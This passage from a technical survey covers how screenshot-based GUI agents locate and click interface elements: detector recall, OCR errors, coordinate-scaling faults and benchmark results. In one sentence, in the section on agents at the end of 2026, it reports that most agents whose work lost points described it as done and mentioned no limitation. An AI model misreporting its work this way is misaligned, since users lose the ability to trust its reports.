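Detectors usually shrink a screenshot to a fixed size before processing it. Take a calendar on a screenshot 1,440 pixels wide, with date cells 24 pixels across. At a detector width of 640, each cell shrinks to

$$24 \times \frac{640}{1440} \approx 11 \text{ pixels}$$

and at 1,280 to about 21. The network then reduces the picture further. In a layer that keeps one value for every 16 pixels, the date cell is two-thirds of a value wide at the lower setting and one and a third at the higher. Two neighboring dates can end up sharing a value.

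Such a cell isn't even unusually small. The median element in TargetFinder's screenshots measures about 9 pixels on its shorter side after they shrink to 640. Recall falls quickly below that:

| Elements counted | TargetFinder's recall | OmniParser's recall |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.840 | 0.651 |
| Smallest 50% | 0.700 | 0.478 |
| Smallest 30% | 0.603 | 0.390 |
| Smallest 10% | 0.303 | 0.214 |

These figures overstate the problem a little, because a small placement error lowers IoU more when the box is small. If a detector finds a 10-pixel-square icon but places the box 3 pixels too far right and 3 too low, the IoU is 49/151, or 0.32, and the icon counts as missed, even though a click at the center of the box would still hit it. But most of the loss is probably real, because the network retains so little information about a small icon.

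Of the remedies Ben Akouche and colleagues tried, extra training on small elements and an added high-resolution layer barely helped. Larger models helped but ran more slowly. The simplest effective change was a larger input, which they tested by training versions at 640, 1,280 and 1,920 pixels. Cutting the screenshot into overlapping tiles and running the detector on each also helped, but took longer than they had expected. They suggest a small model at 1,920 pixels if an agent can spend 200 milliseconds on detection with hardware like theirs.

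Zooming the browser to 200% helps the detector because the date cell becomes twice as wide and twice as tall in the screenshot, though less of the page fits in the window and the site may rearrange its layout. Using a high-density display doesn't help by itself. The screenshot has twice as many pixels in each direction, but the detector discards the extra detail when it shrinks the image to the same width.

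OCR can find some elements that the detector misses, provided they contain text. If the detector misses the calendar cell for the 14th, OCR may still find "14" and put a box around it. The small arrow that turns the calendar to the next month has no text for OCR to find, so builders should test unlabeled icons separately.

### False elements

A detector may mistake a picture of a control for a real one that responds to clicks. This can happen with a "Download" button drawn in an advertisement, or with a help article's picture of a settings page. The DOM would show that these controls are parts of an image, but an agent that sees only pixels has to infer this from the surroundings or from the failed click.

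Most false boxes are around logos, dividers or pieces of photographs. They mainly lengthen the list of boxes, which makes the right one harder to pick. Ben Akouche and colleagues left OCR out of the OmniParser comparison because it greatly increased the number of false positives, so their figures describe OmniParser's detector and not the full list an agent would receive. By their standard, a box around an ordinary word is often an error, but it may be the agent's only box on a link that the detector missed.

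A detector may also find a real element but give it the wrong class. TargetFinder's F1 drops from 0.885 to 0.723 when the class has to be right as well as the position. An agent can usually tell a text field from a button by its appearance or wording, so a wrong class does little harm unless the harness acts on it, for example by refusing to type into anything that isn't labeled as a text field.

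### A link inside a longer line

Lu and colleagues published three failures from their own tests of OmniParser. In one, the task was to click the word "MORE", but OCR didn't detect the bold word separately and returned only a longer text box that contained it. The harness clicked the center of that box, which was outside the link. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the OCR module, which can't tell which part of a text is clickable.

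With made-up numbers, suppose the text box runs from x = 100 to x = 500 and the link from 440 to 500. The harness clicks at

$$\frac{100 + 500}{2} = 300$$

which is 140 pixels to the left of the link. The box contains the entire link, so a score based on coverage would be perfect. The IoU between the two, if they are equally tall, is only 60/400, or 0.15.

The language model may have made no mistake here. It had to return a box number, and it returned the number of the only box that contains "MORE". It has no way to specify the right-hand end of that box, so a retry will probably produce the same result. Clicks on the other elements still land accurately, which distinguishes this fault from a scaling error, where every click is shifted.

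A harness can fix many such cases without a new model. Some OCR engines return a box for each word as well as each line, and the harness can list these separately. If it has only the line's box, it can estimate the word's position from the character count. For example, if a line of 40 characters runs from 100 to 500 pixels and "MORE" is the last four characters, the word should run from 460 to 500. It actually starts at 440, because bold capitals are wider than average, but a click at 480 still hits the link. The method requires that the OCR read the word correctly and that the model can specify a word within a box.

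### One parser, many scores

Three larger projects have also tested OmniParser, and their results look contradictory at first.

Gurbuz, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Moving Beyond Sparse Grounding with Complete Screen Parsing Supervision*, built the ScreenParse dataset from 771,000 web screenshots with 21 million labeled elements. Their software opened each page in a 1,440 by 900 pixel window, took the elements from the DOM, and removed hidden and duplicate ones. A vision-language model then assigned each remaining element to one of 55 classes and filtered out badly labeled pages. The team trained both ordinary detectors and ScreenVLM, the small parser that needs no separate OCR, on this dataset.

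The main score on ScreenParse is PageIoU, which merges all the detected boxes into one area, does the same for the reference boxes, and computes the IoU of the two areas. OmniParser v2 scored 0.270, a detector called RT-DETRv2 trained on ScreenParse scored 0.600, and ScreenVLM scored 0.606. Retraining OmniParser's detector on ScreenParse raised its score to 0.503. OmniParser's original score is low partly because ScreenParse counts headings, paragraphs and containers such as navigation bars as elements, and OmniParser's detector was trained to find only things to click.

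PageIoU has a serious weakness as a guide for agents. If a parser draws one box around five adjacent buttons, the total area covered is almost right, but the agent has one choice instead of five. ScreenVLM's results on the phone screenshots in ScreenSpot suggest that something like this happens. Its boxes covered 85% of the target pixels but matched only 6.6% of the targets with an IoU of at least 0.5. RT-DETRv2 covered 74% of the pixels and matched 58% of the targets. The gap was much narrower on ScreenSpot's websites, which resemble ScreenVLM's training data. There, ScreenVLM matched 56% of the targets and RT-DETRv2 matched 77%. RT-DETRv2 is the safer choice for clicking on both kinds of screen, although it returns no text.

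ScreenVLM is small and fast. It has 316 million parameters, including its image encoder, and took an average of 276 milliseconds per screenshot on an H100, a data-center GPU, compared with about 1.3 seconds for a two-billion-parameter model. Gurbuz and colleagues doubled the weight of element types and positions in its training so that long passages of text wouldn't dominate. This raised its recall on ScreenSpot's desktop screenshots from 13% to 22%, but still left most targets without a usable box.

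*GUI-360°* (Mu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested parsers on screenshots of Word, Excel and PowerPoint. It took reference boxes from the Windows accessibility interface and counted a detected box as a match only if its IoU with a reference box was above 0.5. OmniParser v2 had a recall of 0.462 and an F1 of 0.408. Its recall was 0.525 in Word and 0.590 in PowerPoint but only 0.217 in Excel, where the grid brings the average screenshot to about 410 elements. General-purpose models asked to list the elements without a detector did far worse, with F1 scores of 0.128 for OpenAI's o3 and 0.089 for GPT-5.

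OmniParser and OmniParser v2 have identical results in Excel on all five measures, to the third decimal, although their results differ in Word and PowerPoint. One Excel row may be a copy of the other, so the Excel figures may be unreliable.

DeskForge's developers trained another detector on screenshots of real Linux programs arranged in overlapping windows. They tested it on GroundCUA, a dataset of screenshots from 87 desktop applications in which people labeled every visible element, according to *CUA-Suite*. The new detector reached a group F1 of 62.2%, against 58.6% for OmniParser v2 and 57.6% for a YOLO detector trained on ScreenParse. On center-hit F1, the three scored 87.0%, 86.2% and 85.9%. The new detector's lead over OmniParser therefore shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.8 when detections are scored by where a click would land. The three detectors also ran at different confidence thresholds,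 from 0.005 for OmniParser to 0.10 for DeskForge's own, and F1 depends on the threshold.

OmniParser's later detector or parser therefore has all of these scores:

| Test | Screens | Source of the reference boxes | Measure | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TargetFinder | Desktop and web | People | F1 | 0.698 |
| GUI-360 | Office programs | Accessibility interface | F1, averaged over screenshots | 0.408 |
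| DeskForge's comparison | 87 desktop programs | People | Group F1 | 0.586 |
| DeskForge's comparison | 87 desktop programs | People | Center-hit F1 | 0.862 |
| ScreenParse | Web pages | DOM, with filtering | PageIoU | 0.270 |

These numbers can't be compared with one another, because the screens differ and so do the rules for what counts as an element and what counts as finding it. The averaging differs too. Mu and colleagues compute F1 for each screenshot and then take the mean, so a crowded spreadsheet counts as much as a nearly empty document. DeskForge's comparison pools all the elements, which gives crowded screens more influence.

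The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. On GroundCUA, OmniParser v2 scores higher than the YOLO detector trained on ScreenParse on group F1 (58.6% to 57.6%) but lower on PageIoU (0.361 to 0.379). A builder choosing a parser would learn more by marking the needed elements by hand in a few hundred screenshots of the sites the agent will use, then counting how many clicks at the centers of the parser's boxes hit those elements.

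### Misread characters

All of these scores concern boxes. A parser can find every element and still attach the wrong words.

The usual measure for OCR is the character error rate,

$$\text{CER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of characters that the OCR engine substituted, deleted and inserted, and *N* is the length of the true text. If it reads "Continue" as "Contlnue", the rate is 1/8, or 12.5%. If it reads "$1,299.00" as "$1,299.80", the rate is 1/9, or about 11%. A language model will have no trouble with the misspelled button. It has no reason to doubt the price.

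The evaluations above provide no error rate of this kind for interface text. The tests of TargetFinder and DeskForge's detector leave text out, and ScreenVLM's scores cover the position and type of each element but not the text the model outputs. Mu and colleagues report the closest figure, a "text similarity" of 0.568 for OmniParser v2. This score compares the meaning of each element's name with the name in the accessibility interface, and it includes icons whose names appear nowhere on the screen, so it doesn't mean that 43% of the text is wrong.

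Even a low error rate per character can be a problem for long strings. If OCR reads each character correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets a ten-digit order number entirely right about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). The 99% is an assumed figure, and the real rate will vary with the font, size, contrast and language.

Agent builders can easily measure OCR errors on ordinary websites, because the DOM contains the correct text. They can take a screenshot, run OCR on it, and compare the result with the visible text of each element. The software behind ScreenParse also relies on the DOM, using the page's own text where it exists and OCR only as an optional fallback.

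The harness should treat labels and values differently. A loose text match is fine for finding a button, since "Contlnue" is clearly a misreading of "Continue". For a price, date or account number, the agent can enlarge that part of the page and read it again before using the value. Two matching readings can still be wrong, since the same OCR engine may repeat its error, but if they differ, at least one is wrong.

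### Misread icons

In another of OmniParser's published failures, the parser drew a correct box around an icon but described the icon wrongly. The task was to find the button for more information, an icon of three dots in the upper right of the screen. The captioning model, which received only the cropped image of the icon, described it as "a loading or buffering indicator", and the agent failed the task.

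This error is worse than a vague caption such as "three dots", because the language model could still have worked out the icon's purpose from its position. The wrong caption gives the model a reason to rule out the correct button. It could also lead an agent to wait for a page that has already finished loading.

Lu and colleagues suggest training the captioning model with the whole screenshot in view. An easier precaution is to have the model describe both an icon's shape and its likely purpose, for example "three dots, possibly a menu", so that the caption still records what the icon looks like if the guess is wrong. This loses some of the clarity that purpose-based captions were meant to provide, so a builder would need to test whether it helps on balance.

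### Seven identical switches

In the remaining published case, the parser made no mistake with any single element. The screen listed seven alarms, each with a switch, and the task concerned the alarm for 7:30. All seven switches had boxes, but GPT-4V chose the wrong one instead of number 27. Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4V often made this mistake when OmniParser's output contained repeated icons or texts.

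The list describes each switch in nearly the same words and doesn't show which time belongs to which switch. The model has to work this out from the picture by following the row from "7:30" to the switch and then reading the small number beside it. A detector could score 100% on every measure in this section without solving this problem. The same arrangement is common on websites, which may have an "Add to cart" button under every product, a "Select" button beside every flight, or a "Delete" link in every row of a table.

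Lu and colleagues propose more detailed descriptions for repeated elements. On a simple list, the harness can generate these from the coordinates. If "7:30" is centered at a height of 412 pixels and one switch at 415, while the other switches are at least 60 pixels away, the harness can describe that switch as "switch, same row as 7:30". Product grids are harder because the nearest text may belong to a neighboring product, so the harness must first find the edges of each card. The DOM often resolves this, since a button and its product's name are usually in the same container.

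### How misses add up

Most tasks need several clicks, so a small error rate per click can ruin a large share of them. If each needed element has a probability *r* of being in the list, and the misses are independent, all *n* elements are there with probability *rⁿ*. For eight clicks:

| Recall per element | All eight elements in the list |
|---|---|
| 0.84 | 25% |
| 0.95 | 66% |
| 0.99 | 92% |
| 0.994 | 95% |

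The top row uses TargetFinder's overall recall, and 25% is surely too pessimistic for a real agent built on it. The elements a task needs tend to be larger than average and to have text on them, so OCR may find them when the detector doesn't. Many of the boxes that count as misses are also accurate enough to click. The useful measure is recall on the elements that tasks require, counting an element as found if a click at the center of the predicted box lands on it.

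An agent can also recover from a miss, for example by scrolling or zooming and taking a new screenshot. If it recovers half the time and the detector's recall is 0.95, the chance of getting through each step rises from 0.95 to 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.975, and the chance of completing all eight steps rises from 66% to 82%. Running the detector again on the same screenshot won't help, because it will normally return the same boxes.

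The calculation leaves out wrong choices, which can do more harm than failing to find an element, because an agent that can't find a button at least has a chance to stop. In DeskForge's tests of models that carry out clicks, Gurbuz and colleagues show runs in which one misplaced click deleted a neighboring item, put a value into the wrong field, or hit the Cancel button beside the right one and discarded the input.

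The weakest assumption is that the detector's misses are independent. A detector that misses a site's unlabeled "next" arrow on one page will probably miss it on every page. In the extreme case, a task uses the same control eight times and the detector either always finds it or never does. A recall of 0.95 then means that the detector finds the control every time in 95% of such tasks, and the other 5% fail however often the agent tries.

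## Models that point at the screen without a separate detector

A direct-pointing model takes a screenshot and an instruction such as "click the next arrow", and directly outputs the coordinates to click, so it can click an arrow that a detector would have missed.

### Learning to write coordinates

Training such a model takes many screenshots, each paired with an instruction and the location of the element it refers to. Lei, Gao and Shou (2025), in *Grounding Multimodal Large Language Model in GUI World*, built a program to collect this data. It opened pages from 118 web domains, scrolled to the bottom with the Page Down key, and saved screenshots along with the name, type and position of each element. It collected half a million screenshots with 35 million labeled elements. The team used templates written by GPT-4 to turn labels such as "go back" into instructions such as "Where is the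 button to go back to the previous page?"

The positions came from UI Automation, the Windows accessibility interface. A model trained this way shares a weakness with OmniParser's detector, because the training data for both leaves out controls that the page's structure doesn't describe.

Most direct-pointing models learn to write the location as text. For a Search button centered at (920, 42), the right answer might be `click(920, 42)`. Training minimizes

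$$L = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid y_{<i},\ \text{screenshot},\ \text{instruction})$$

where the *y_i* are the successive tokens of that answer. This is the ordinary loss for a language model, and it doesn't measure distance. If the model writes numbers digit by digit, 820 and 120 each differ from 920 by one digit, although one click would be 100 pixels off and the other 800. Reinforcement learning can correct for this by rewarding any click that lands inside the element.

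In Lei and colleagues' own model, a small decoder combines the screenshot with the request and returns a bounding box directly as numbers. A larger model does the planning and calls this component when an action needs a location. Like a detector, the component is separate from the planning model, but it locates only the requested element and doesn't list the others.

### What goes away with the list

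A model that points directly at the screen doesn't use a list of detected elements, so no merging rule can discard a product card, and no captioning model can mistake three dots for a loading indicator. The model can point at the right-hand end of a line of text, so the "MORE" link that OmniParser could not click needs no special handling. On the screen with seven alarms, the model still has to match "7:30" to the right switch, but it doesn't have to read a small number beside that switch.

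Without a separate detector, the builder loses the parser's list of page elements, which shows whether a button was missing, badly described or not chosen. After a bad click, the log holds only a pair of coordinates and perhaps a sentence of reasoning. The list also restricts the agent to known targets, whereas a pointing model can click anywhere, including the gap between two buttons. With known targets, a harness can ask for confirmation before the agent clicks any box that contains the word "Delete".

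The choice between a separate detector and a pointing model also affects privacy and hardware requirements. A YOLO detector can run on the user's own computer, and an agent like CAAP, which sends only text to its language model, never has to upload the screenshot. The strongest pointing models run on their providers' servers, so an agent using them must upload the whole screenshot.

Coordinates also introduce a new kind of error, because the model and the harness may use different scales. In *PointerBench*, Sacco, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,500 instructions, each paired with a screenshot of 1,024 by 768 pixels. They asked for pixel coordinates, but Gemini 3.7 Flash mostly used a scale from 0 to 1,000 and scored 3.1%. Converting its answers to pixels raised its score to 78.1%. The same conversion raised Qwen3.8 Max from 2.8% to 55.4%.

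On that scale, a button at pixel (512, 600) becomes (500, 781). If the agent uses those numbers as pixels, it clicks 12 pixels too far left and below the bottom of the screen. When an agent clicks too low, and the error grows further down the page, it makes sense to check the scale before concluding that the model misjudged where the element was.

The benchmark also shows how much pointing accuracy depends on the target:

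| Success rate (%) | Spreadsheets | Professional programs | Word in a text | Single character | Text cursor position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.6 | 82.4 | 90.2 | 70.4 | 64.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.8 | 82.0 | 76.8 | 48.1 | 51.9 |
| GTA1-32B | 65.0 | 70.2 | 70.5 | 11.1 | 22.5 |
| UI-Venus-2-9B | 64.2 | 73.6 | 52.7 | 11.1 | 25.7 |

The last two rows show open-weight models trained specifically to find interface elements. They score within about 12 points of the large general models on professional programs but fall far behind on single characters. This second gap matters much more for editing a document than for booking a flight.

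Icons remain difficult even without a captioning model. In the professional programs, they made up 38.0% of the examples but 57.3% of the failures that Sacco and colleagues pooled, so icons were a little over twice as likely to be missed as other targets.

### WebSight, an agent from 2025

Bhathal and Gupta (2025), in *WebSight*, describe a complete web agent built around a direct-pointing model. It divides each task among four roles:

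- A planning agent writes a list of steps at the start.
- A reasoning agent looks at the current screenshot and describes the next action in words, for example "Click the blue 'Login' button".
- An action agent, the seven-billion-parameter model WebSight-7B, turns that description into a click with coordinates. It can also type, scroll, drag or wait.
- A verification agent checks how the page has changed and updates a short memory of recent steps.

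WebSight-7B is a version of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a direct-pointing model. Bhathal and Gupta adapted UI-TARS with about 23,000 labeled web screenshots, which took about six hours on two graphics cards. They wanted the new model to follow short English instructions reliably, because the original often answered in Chinese.

On Showdown Clicks, a test built from people's clicks on macOS, WebSight-7B scored 58.8%, compared with 64.3% for OpenAI's computer-use model and 53.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Bhathal and Gupta give no score for UI-TARS-1.5-7B before their training, so we can't tell how much the training helped. They list WebSight-7B at 2.8 seconds per click, slower than a UI-TARS model ten times larger. The larger model presumably ran on different hardware, so I would not read much into the latency figures.

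On WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, the full WebSight agent completed 34 of 50 tasks (68.0%), from a filtered set that excludes tasks made impossible by changes to the sites. With so few tasks, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, much larger than WebSight's one-point lead over another agent, Runner H (67.0%). Browser Use, which reads the page's code, had reported 89.1%, but some of the compared agents ran on the full benchmark, so the scores are not all directly comparable.

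WebSight answered 35 of the 50 tasks and got 34 right. In the other 15, it looped until its ten minutes ran out. Bhathal and Gupta traced seven of these loops to the reasoning agent, five to the planning agent and three to the model that clicks. The planner and reasoner both ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model chosen for its price, so a better one might have raised the score without any change to the clicking model.

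### Screenshot agents at the end of 2026

Much stronger models have since taken over all four of these roles. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested them on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, and published the results on December 8 as *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026). The agents received screenshots and could click, type and scroll, but had no access to the document's text or the accessibility tree. These programs draw much of their interface on a canvas, so the study covers the case in which the page's code is least useful.

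GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%, which is an average that includes partial credit, not the share of tasks they finished perfectly. Most of the lost points were on two tasks that required following a drawn line. On the other 50 tasks, Opus 5.5 scored 100% and Astra 99.9%.

Five of the models, including the much cheaper Claude Haiku 5.5, lost points by misreading the screen but none through errors in clicking, typing or saving. For the seven models Artificial Analysis audited, reading errors accounted for 48% to 100% of each model's losses. In 349 of 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent ended by describing the work as done and mentioned no limitation. Running the task again only partly helps, because for four of the models, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items the model got wrong every time.

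Scores are also high on OSWorld, an older set of 369 mostly short desktop tasks. People completed 72.36% of them in the original study, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026). Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% on the revised version, which it achieved without an accessibility tree or a separate channel for code.

Harder tests separate the models more. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, built 305 tasks in which each subgoal depends on the one before, with about nine subgoals per task. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed every feasible subgoal in 77.7% of them. The team also measured how often each kind of action moved the agent toward its subgoal:

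| Model | Clicks that made progress | Drags and pointer moves that made progress |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.5% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9% | 66.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 82.7% | 51.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 41.9% | 38.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 39.0% | 24.2% |

A perfectly placed click on the wrong button makes no progress, so these percentages don't measure pointing accuracy. They also depend on the judgments of a language model, which agreed with people much less about progress than about whether a subgoal was complete. But Wang and colleagues found plain misses in MiniMax M3's runs, such as failing to hit the x that closes a window, and say that Claude and GPT-5.6 rarely make such errors. Size doesn't guarantee good clicking. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about a hundred times as many as Qwen 3.8 27B.

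The lowest scores come from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark by XLANG Lab with 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim using receipts, bank records and an email that arrives partway through. When the benchmark was released in June, the best agent finished 20.6% of the tasks. By December, Claude Opus 5 had finished 44.3%, with a partial score of 77.7%, according to Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard. A task counts as finished only if all of its roughly 27 checkpoints pass, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page. These two scores imply that Opus 5 earned about 60% of the points on the tasks it didn't finish.

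*OSWorld 2.0* attributes the failures to agents forgetting constraints, missing messages, guessing when they should have asked the user, and skipping checks. Poor pointing explains only a small part of the failures. The agents spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and repairing their own mistakes. They observed the computer through screenshots but did not do all the work by clicking. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and programming interfaces.

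### Does a strong model still need a parser?

A parser greatly improved click accuracy for the models of 2024 and early 2025. On Showdown Clicks, GPT-4o made 29 of 557 clicks correctly (5.2%) on its own and 288 (51.7%) with OmniParser V2, though the time per click rose from 2.5 to 12.6 seconds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without a parser scored slightly higher than GPT-4o with one.

The change since then is clearest on ScreenSpot-Pro. According to the *ScreenSpot-Pro Leaderboard* page, its targets are icons and text in programs such as Photoshop, Premiere and Visual Studio Code. GPT-4o with OmniParser V2 had scored 39.6%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that, without any tools, GPT-6 Astra scores 92.7%, Claude Fable 5 scores 87.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 76.9%.

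There doesn't seem to be a published test of a 2026 frontier model with and without a parser, either on ScreenSpot-Pro or on full tasks. Simple arithmetic suggests that a parser could now lower the score. If the agent may click only on listed elements, its accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = r \times s$$

where *r* is the share of targets that have a usable box and *s* is how often the model picks the right one. To match 92.7%, the parser would need a usable box for at least that share of the targets, even if the model never chose wrongly. OmniParser's detector found 65% of the elements in TargetFinder's test. OCR and loosely fitting boxes would add to that, but 93% on tiny icons is a lot to ask. Some targets, such as the thin line between two spreadsheet rows, would probably never get a box.

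This ceiling disappears if the model can either choose a box or give its own coordinates. The parser's text might then be more useful than its boxes, because the best agents lose most of their points by misreading values. A separate OCR engine would at least make different mistakes from the model, so the agent could look again when the two produce different readings of a price. Artificial Analysis did not test this, and zooming in on the number may work just as well.

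A parser is easier to justify with a weak model. A text-only model can't use a screenshot without one, and a vision-language model that often misses its target might gain as GPT-4o did. But before adding a parser, the builder should rule out a mismatch of scales, which lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's PointerBench score by 75 points, and then try a model trained to point. Qwen 3.8 27B's results suggest that small size alone is no longer a good reason to add a detector. With a frontier model, it makes sense to start without a parser and add one only if the logs show clicks missing their targets.

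### Jobs that still suit a detector

Some tasks require finding every element on a screen, and a model that can point to a named element may not be able to do this. In Mu and colleagues' tests, o3 and GPT-5 were far worse at finding every element than OmniParser. Those models are from 2025 and newer ones may have improved, but a detector still does this in one quick pass.

Some tasks, such as TargetFinder's, still require detecting every element. A pointer that jumps to the nearest button needs the position of every button before the user moves the mouse, and the user gives no instruction for a pointing model to follow. Counting the controls on a site that are too small to tap also requires a box around each one, because a click coordinate doesn't include the control's size.

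A detector's consistency is useful in software testing. With fixed weights and settings, it normally returns the same boxes for the same screenshot, so a changed result suggests that the page has changed. A capable agent may find a checkout button that has moved and carry on, which is good for a shopper but can hide the fault the test was supposed to catch.

Detectors can also produce training data for pointing models by labeling screenshots of programs that expose no usable structure. ScreenParse does something similar for web pages, using labels from the DOM. People would have to check a sample of the detector's boxes, or the new model would learn to miss the same small icons.

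## Getting clicks and keystrokes to the page, and checking that they worked

Whether an agent picks a numbered box or points at the screen directly, the model outputs only text, such as `click(920, 42)`. The harness has to turn that text into a click on a live page and then report the result accurately to the model. If the harness makes a mistake, the agent can miss a button that the model located correctly.

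*WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes many such mistakes in the web agent of the same name and how to repair them. The agent came second in the WebRetriever Challenge 2026, a contest in which agents look up facts on live websites. Each task gives an instruction and a starting page, and the agent must use the site's own menus, filters and tables to find a single answer, with no partial credit. Han used the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, for all four official submissions and changed only the harness.

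At each step, the model receives the task, the five latest screenshots, a text record of its earlier thoughts and actions, and sometimes a one-sentence note about its last action. It receives neither the DOM nor the accessibility tree, and it answers with coordinates. Han divides the harness's work into four stages:

- Parsing: the harness reads an action from the model's reply.
- Execution: it carries out that action on the page.
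- Feedback: it reports what the action did.
- Observation: it gives the model a view containing what the model needs next.

A fault at any stage can look like bad reasoning. For example, an agent may keep clicking an empty part of a page even though its model has located the right button.

### Replies that the harness misreads

Han started from a code template that the organizers gave every team. It was written for UI-TARS 1.5, a direct-pointing model, and its prompt used that model's special markers. Claude occasionally added similar markers, of the kind that end a chat turn, and the harness typed them into search boxes along with the query. One statistics portal searched for the whole string, marker included, and found nothing. Claude's written reasoning identified the cause, but Claude kept producing the marker until it ran out of steps. Each reply went back into the model's history, so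 a marker that appeared once tended to recur.

This happened in 15 of 305 local runs. Of the 13 that Han could score, one succeeded (7.7%), compared with 41.7% of the other runs. The markers may not explain the whole gap, since harder tasks take more steps and so give the model more chances to produce a marker. Han's repair strips the markers before the harness acts. When replayed on 7,705 recorded steps, it changed all 551 contaminated steps and no others.

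The model also sometimes wrote several steps in one reply, inventing the page's responses and a final answer. In one task the harness submitted such an answer at step 1, before the agent had seen any data. WebFovea now keeps only the first action in each reply.

Parsing faults are common in agent software. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 open-source agents for web, desktop and mobile use and found mismatches between the model's replies and the format the code expected in 63% of them. One agent crashed on the coordinates "x=331 y=79" because its parser needed a comma.

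### A click at three quarters of the distance

WebFovea's worst fault involved click coordinates. In the first full run, the browser window measured 1920 by 1080 pixels, but none of the 1,312 clicks landed to the right of x = 1440 or below y = 810, exactly three quarters of the window's width and height.

To find the cause, Han sent the model a test image with six markers at known positions. When the image was 1920 by 1080, the model's coordinates had to be multiplied by 1.324 horizontally and 1.350 vertically to match the markers. At 1440 by 810, they needed almost no correction (1.010 and 0.993). The service running the model had been shrinking large screenshots to about 1440 by 810 before the model received them. The model gave correct positions in the smaller image, and the harness used them as positions on the full-size page.

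The conversion is

$$x_{\text{page}} = x_{\text{model}} \times \frac{W_{\text{page}}}{W_{\text{image}}} \qquad y_{\text{page}} = y_{\text{model}} \times \frac{H_{\text{page}}}{H_{\text{image}}}$$

where *W* and *H* are the width and height of the page's window and of the image the model works from. On a film-search page, the model gave (284, 396) for the "Movie" option. Multiplying both numbers by 4/3 gives (379, 528), which hits it. Without the conversion, the click lands 95 pixels too far left and 132 too high, a miss of about 163 pixels.

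Each click misses its target point by a quarter of that point's distance from the top left corner of the window. A large menu button in that corner may therefore still work, which makes the fault harder to recognize. Clicks cannot reach the right-hand quarter or the bottom quarter of the window, which together cover 44% of its area.

Han's harness now shrinks each screenshot itself, to at most 1440 by 810 pixels, and computes the ratio from the size it sent and the actual size of the window. On a real page, the agent came within 1 to 5 pixels of three targets it had previously missed by 122 to 189 pixels. Han ran 24 tasks with both versions. Successes rose from 8 to 20, and no task that had worked before failed. The old version ran out of steps on 67% of the tasks, the new one on only 4%.

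The new version included other changes, so the scaling repair may not account for all 12 extra successes. Han attributes most of them to the repair because misplaced clicks had kept tasks looping until they ran out of steps. Unlike the new version, the old one could jump straight to any web address, so the comparison may understate the gain.

The model's maker describes the same problem. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) calls mismatched image sizes the primary cause of inaccurate clicks at high resolutions. For the Claude 4.6 models, it gives limits of 1,568 pixels on the longer side and 1.15 million pixels in total. A 1920-by-1080 screenshot has 2.07 million. The largest image of the same shape that fits has a height of

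$$\sqrt{\frac{1{,}150{,}000}{1920/1080}} \approx 804 \text{ pixels}$$

and a width of about 1,430, close to what Han inferred from the clicks. Han's own size of 1440 by 810 is slightly over the stated limit. If the service still shrinks it, clicks at the right edge of the page would be about 13 pixels off, enough to miss a small checkbox. Anthropic's suggested starting size of 1280 by 720 avoids the question.

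Claude Opus 4.7 accepts up to 3.75 million pixels, so it receives a 1920-by-1080 screenshot at full size. A harness that always multiplied coordinates by 4/3 would then click a third too far from the top-left corner, so it should compute the ratio of screen size to image size each time. Software can also get the screen size wrong. Shao and colleagues found that the desktop agent Clevrr-Computer tells the model the screen is 1920 by 1080 whatever its real size. Anthropic also warns that screenshots on Macs often have twice as many pixels in each direction as the coordinate system used for clicks.

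An agent that chooses from numbered boxes largely avoids this fault. Its detector usually runs on the original screenshot, and the model returns a box number, so shrinking the image makes the numbers harder to read but doesn't move the click.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), a study of where web agents fail within a task, attributes some missed clicks to imprecise pointing. In one example, a screenshot agent called Fara reached the right answer on Stack Overflow, a programming forum, but clicked the code beside the small upvote button. Failure counts can combine such misses with those caused by conversion faults. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) classifies a failure as a grounding error when the model's reasoning names the right target but the click misses or doesn't activate it. That definition would count all of WebFovea's misplaced clicks as grounding errors, even though its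 model was accurate to within a few pixels. A test image like Han's distinguishes the two causes.

### Dropdowns that never appear in the screenshot

Many web forms use the browser's own dropdown menu, the HTML element `select`. When a user clicks one, the browser draws the list of options in a separate popup, outside the page. WebFovea's screenshots cover only the page, so the options don't appear in the model's next image, and a better detector wouldn't help. The dropdown still looks closed, as if the click had missed. In one task the model clicked it nine times and gave up.

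Han added an action that takes a position and the name of an option. The harness finds the dropdown at that position in the DOM and sets the option directly. It looks for an exact match, then for one that ignores small differences ("Vietnam" matches "Viet Nam"), and finally for an option that contains the requested text. If nothing matches, the model receives the full list of options, which it has no other way to see. If the model asks for "Guinea" and the list has no option with exactly that name, the search for contained text could select "Papua New Guinea", so the agent should check the chosen value.

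Anthropic reports the same kind of invisible menu and suggests using the keyboard, JavaScript or the DOM. Only the keyboard works without access to the page's code. A screenshot of the whole desktop should include the menu, but taking one can close it. Shao and colleagues found that the screenshot tool in an agent called computer_use_ootb closed the menu before the model could choose an option. The agent then reopened the menu, took another screenshot, and continued in a loop.

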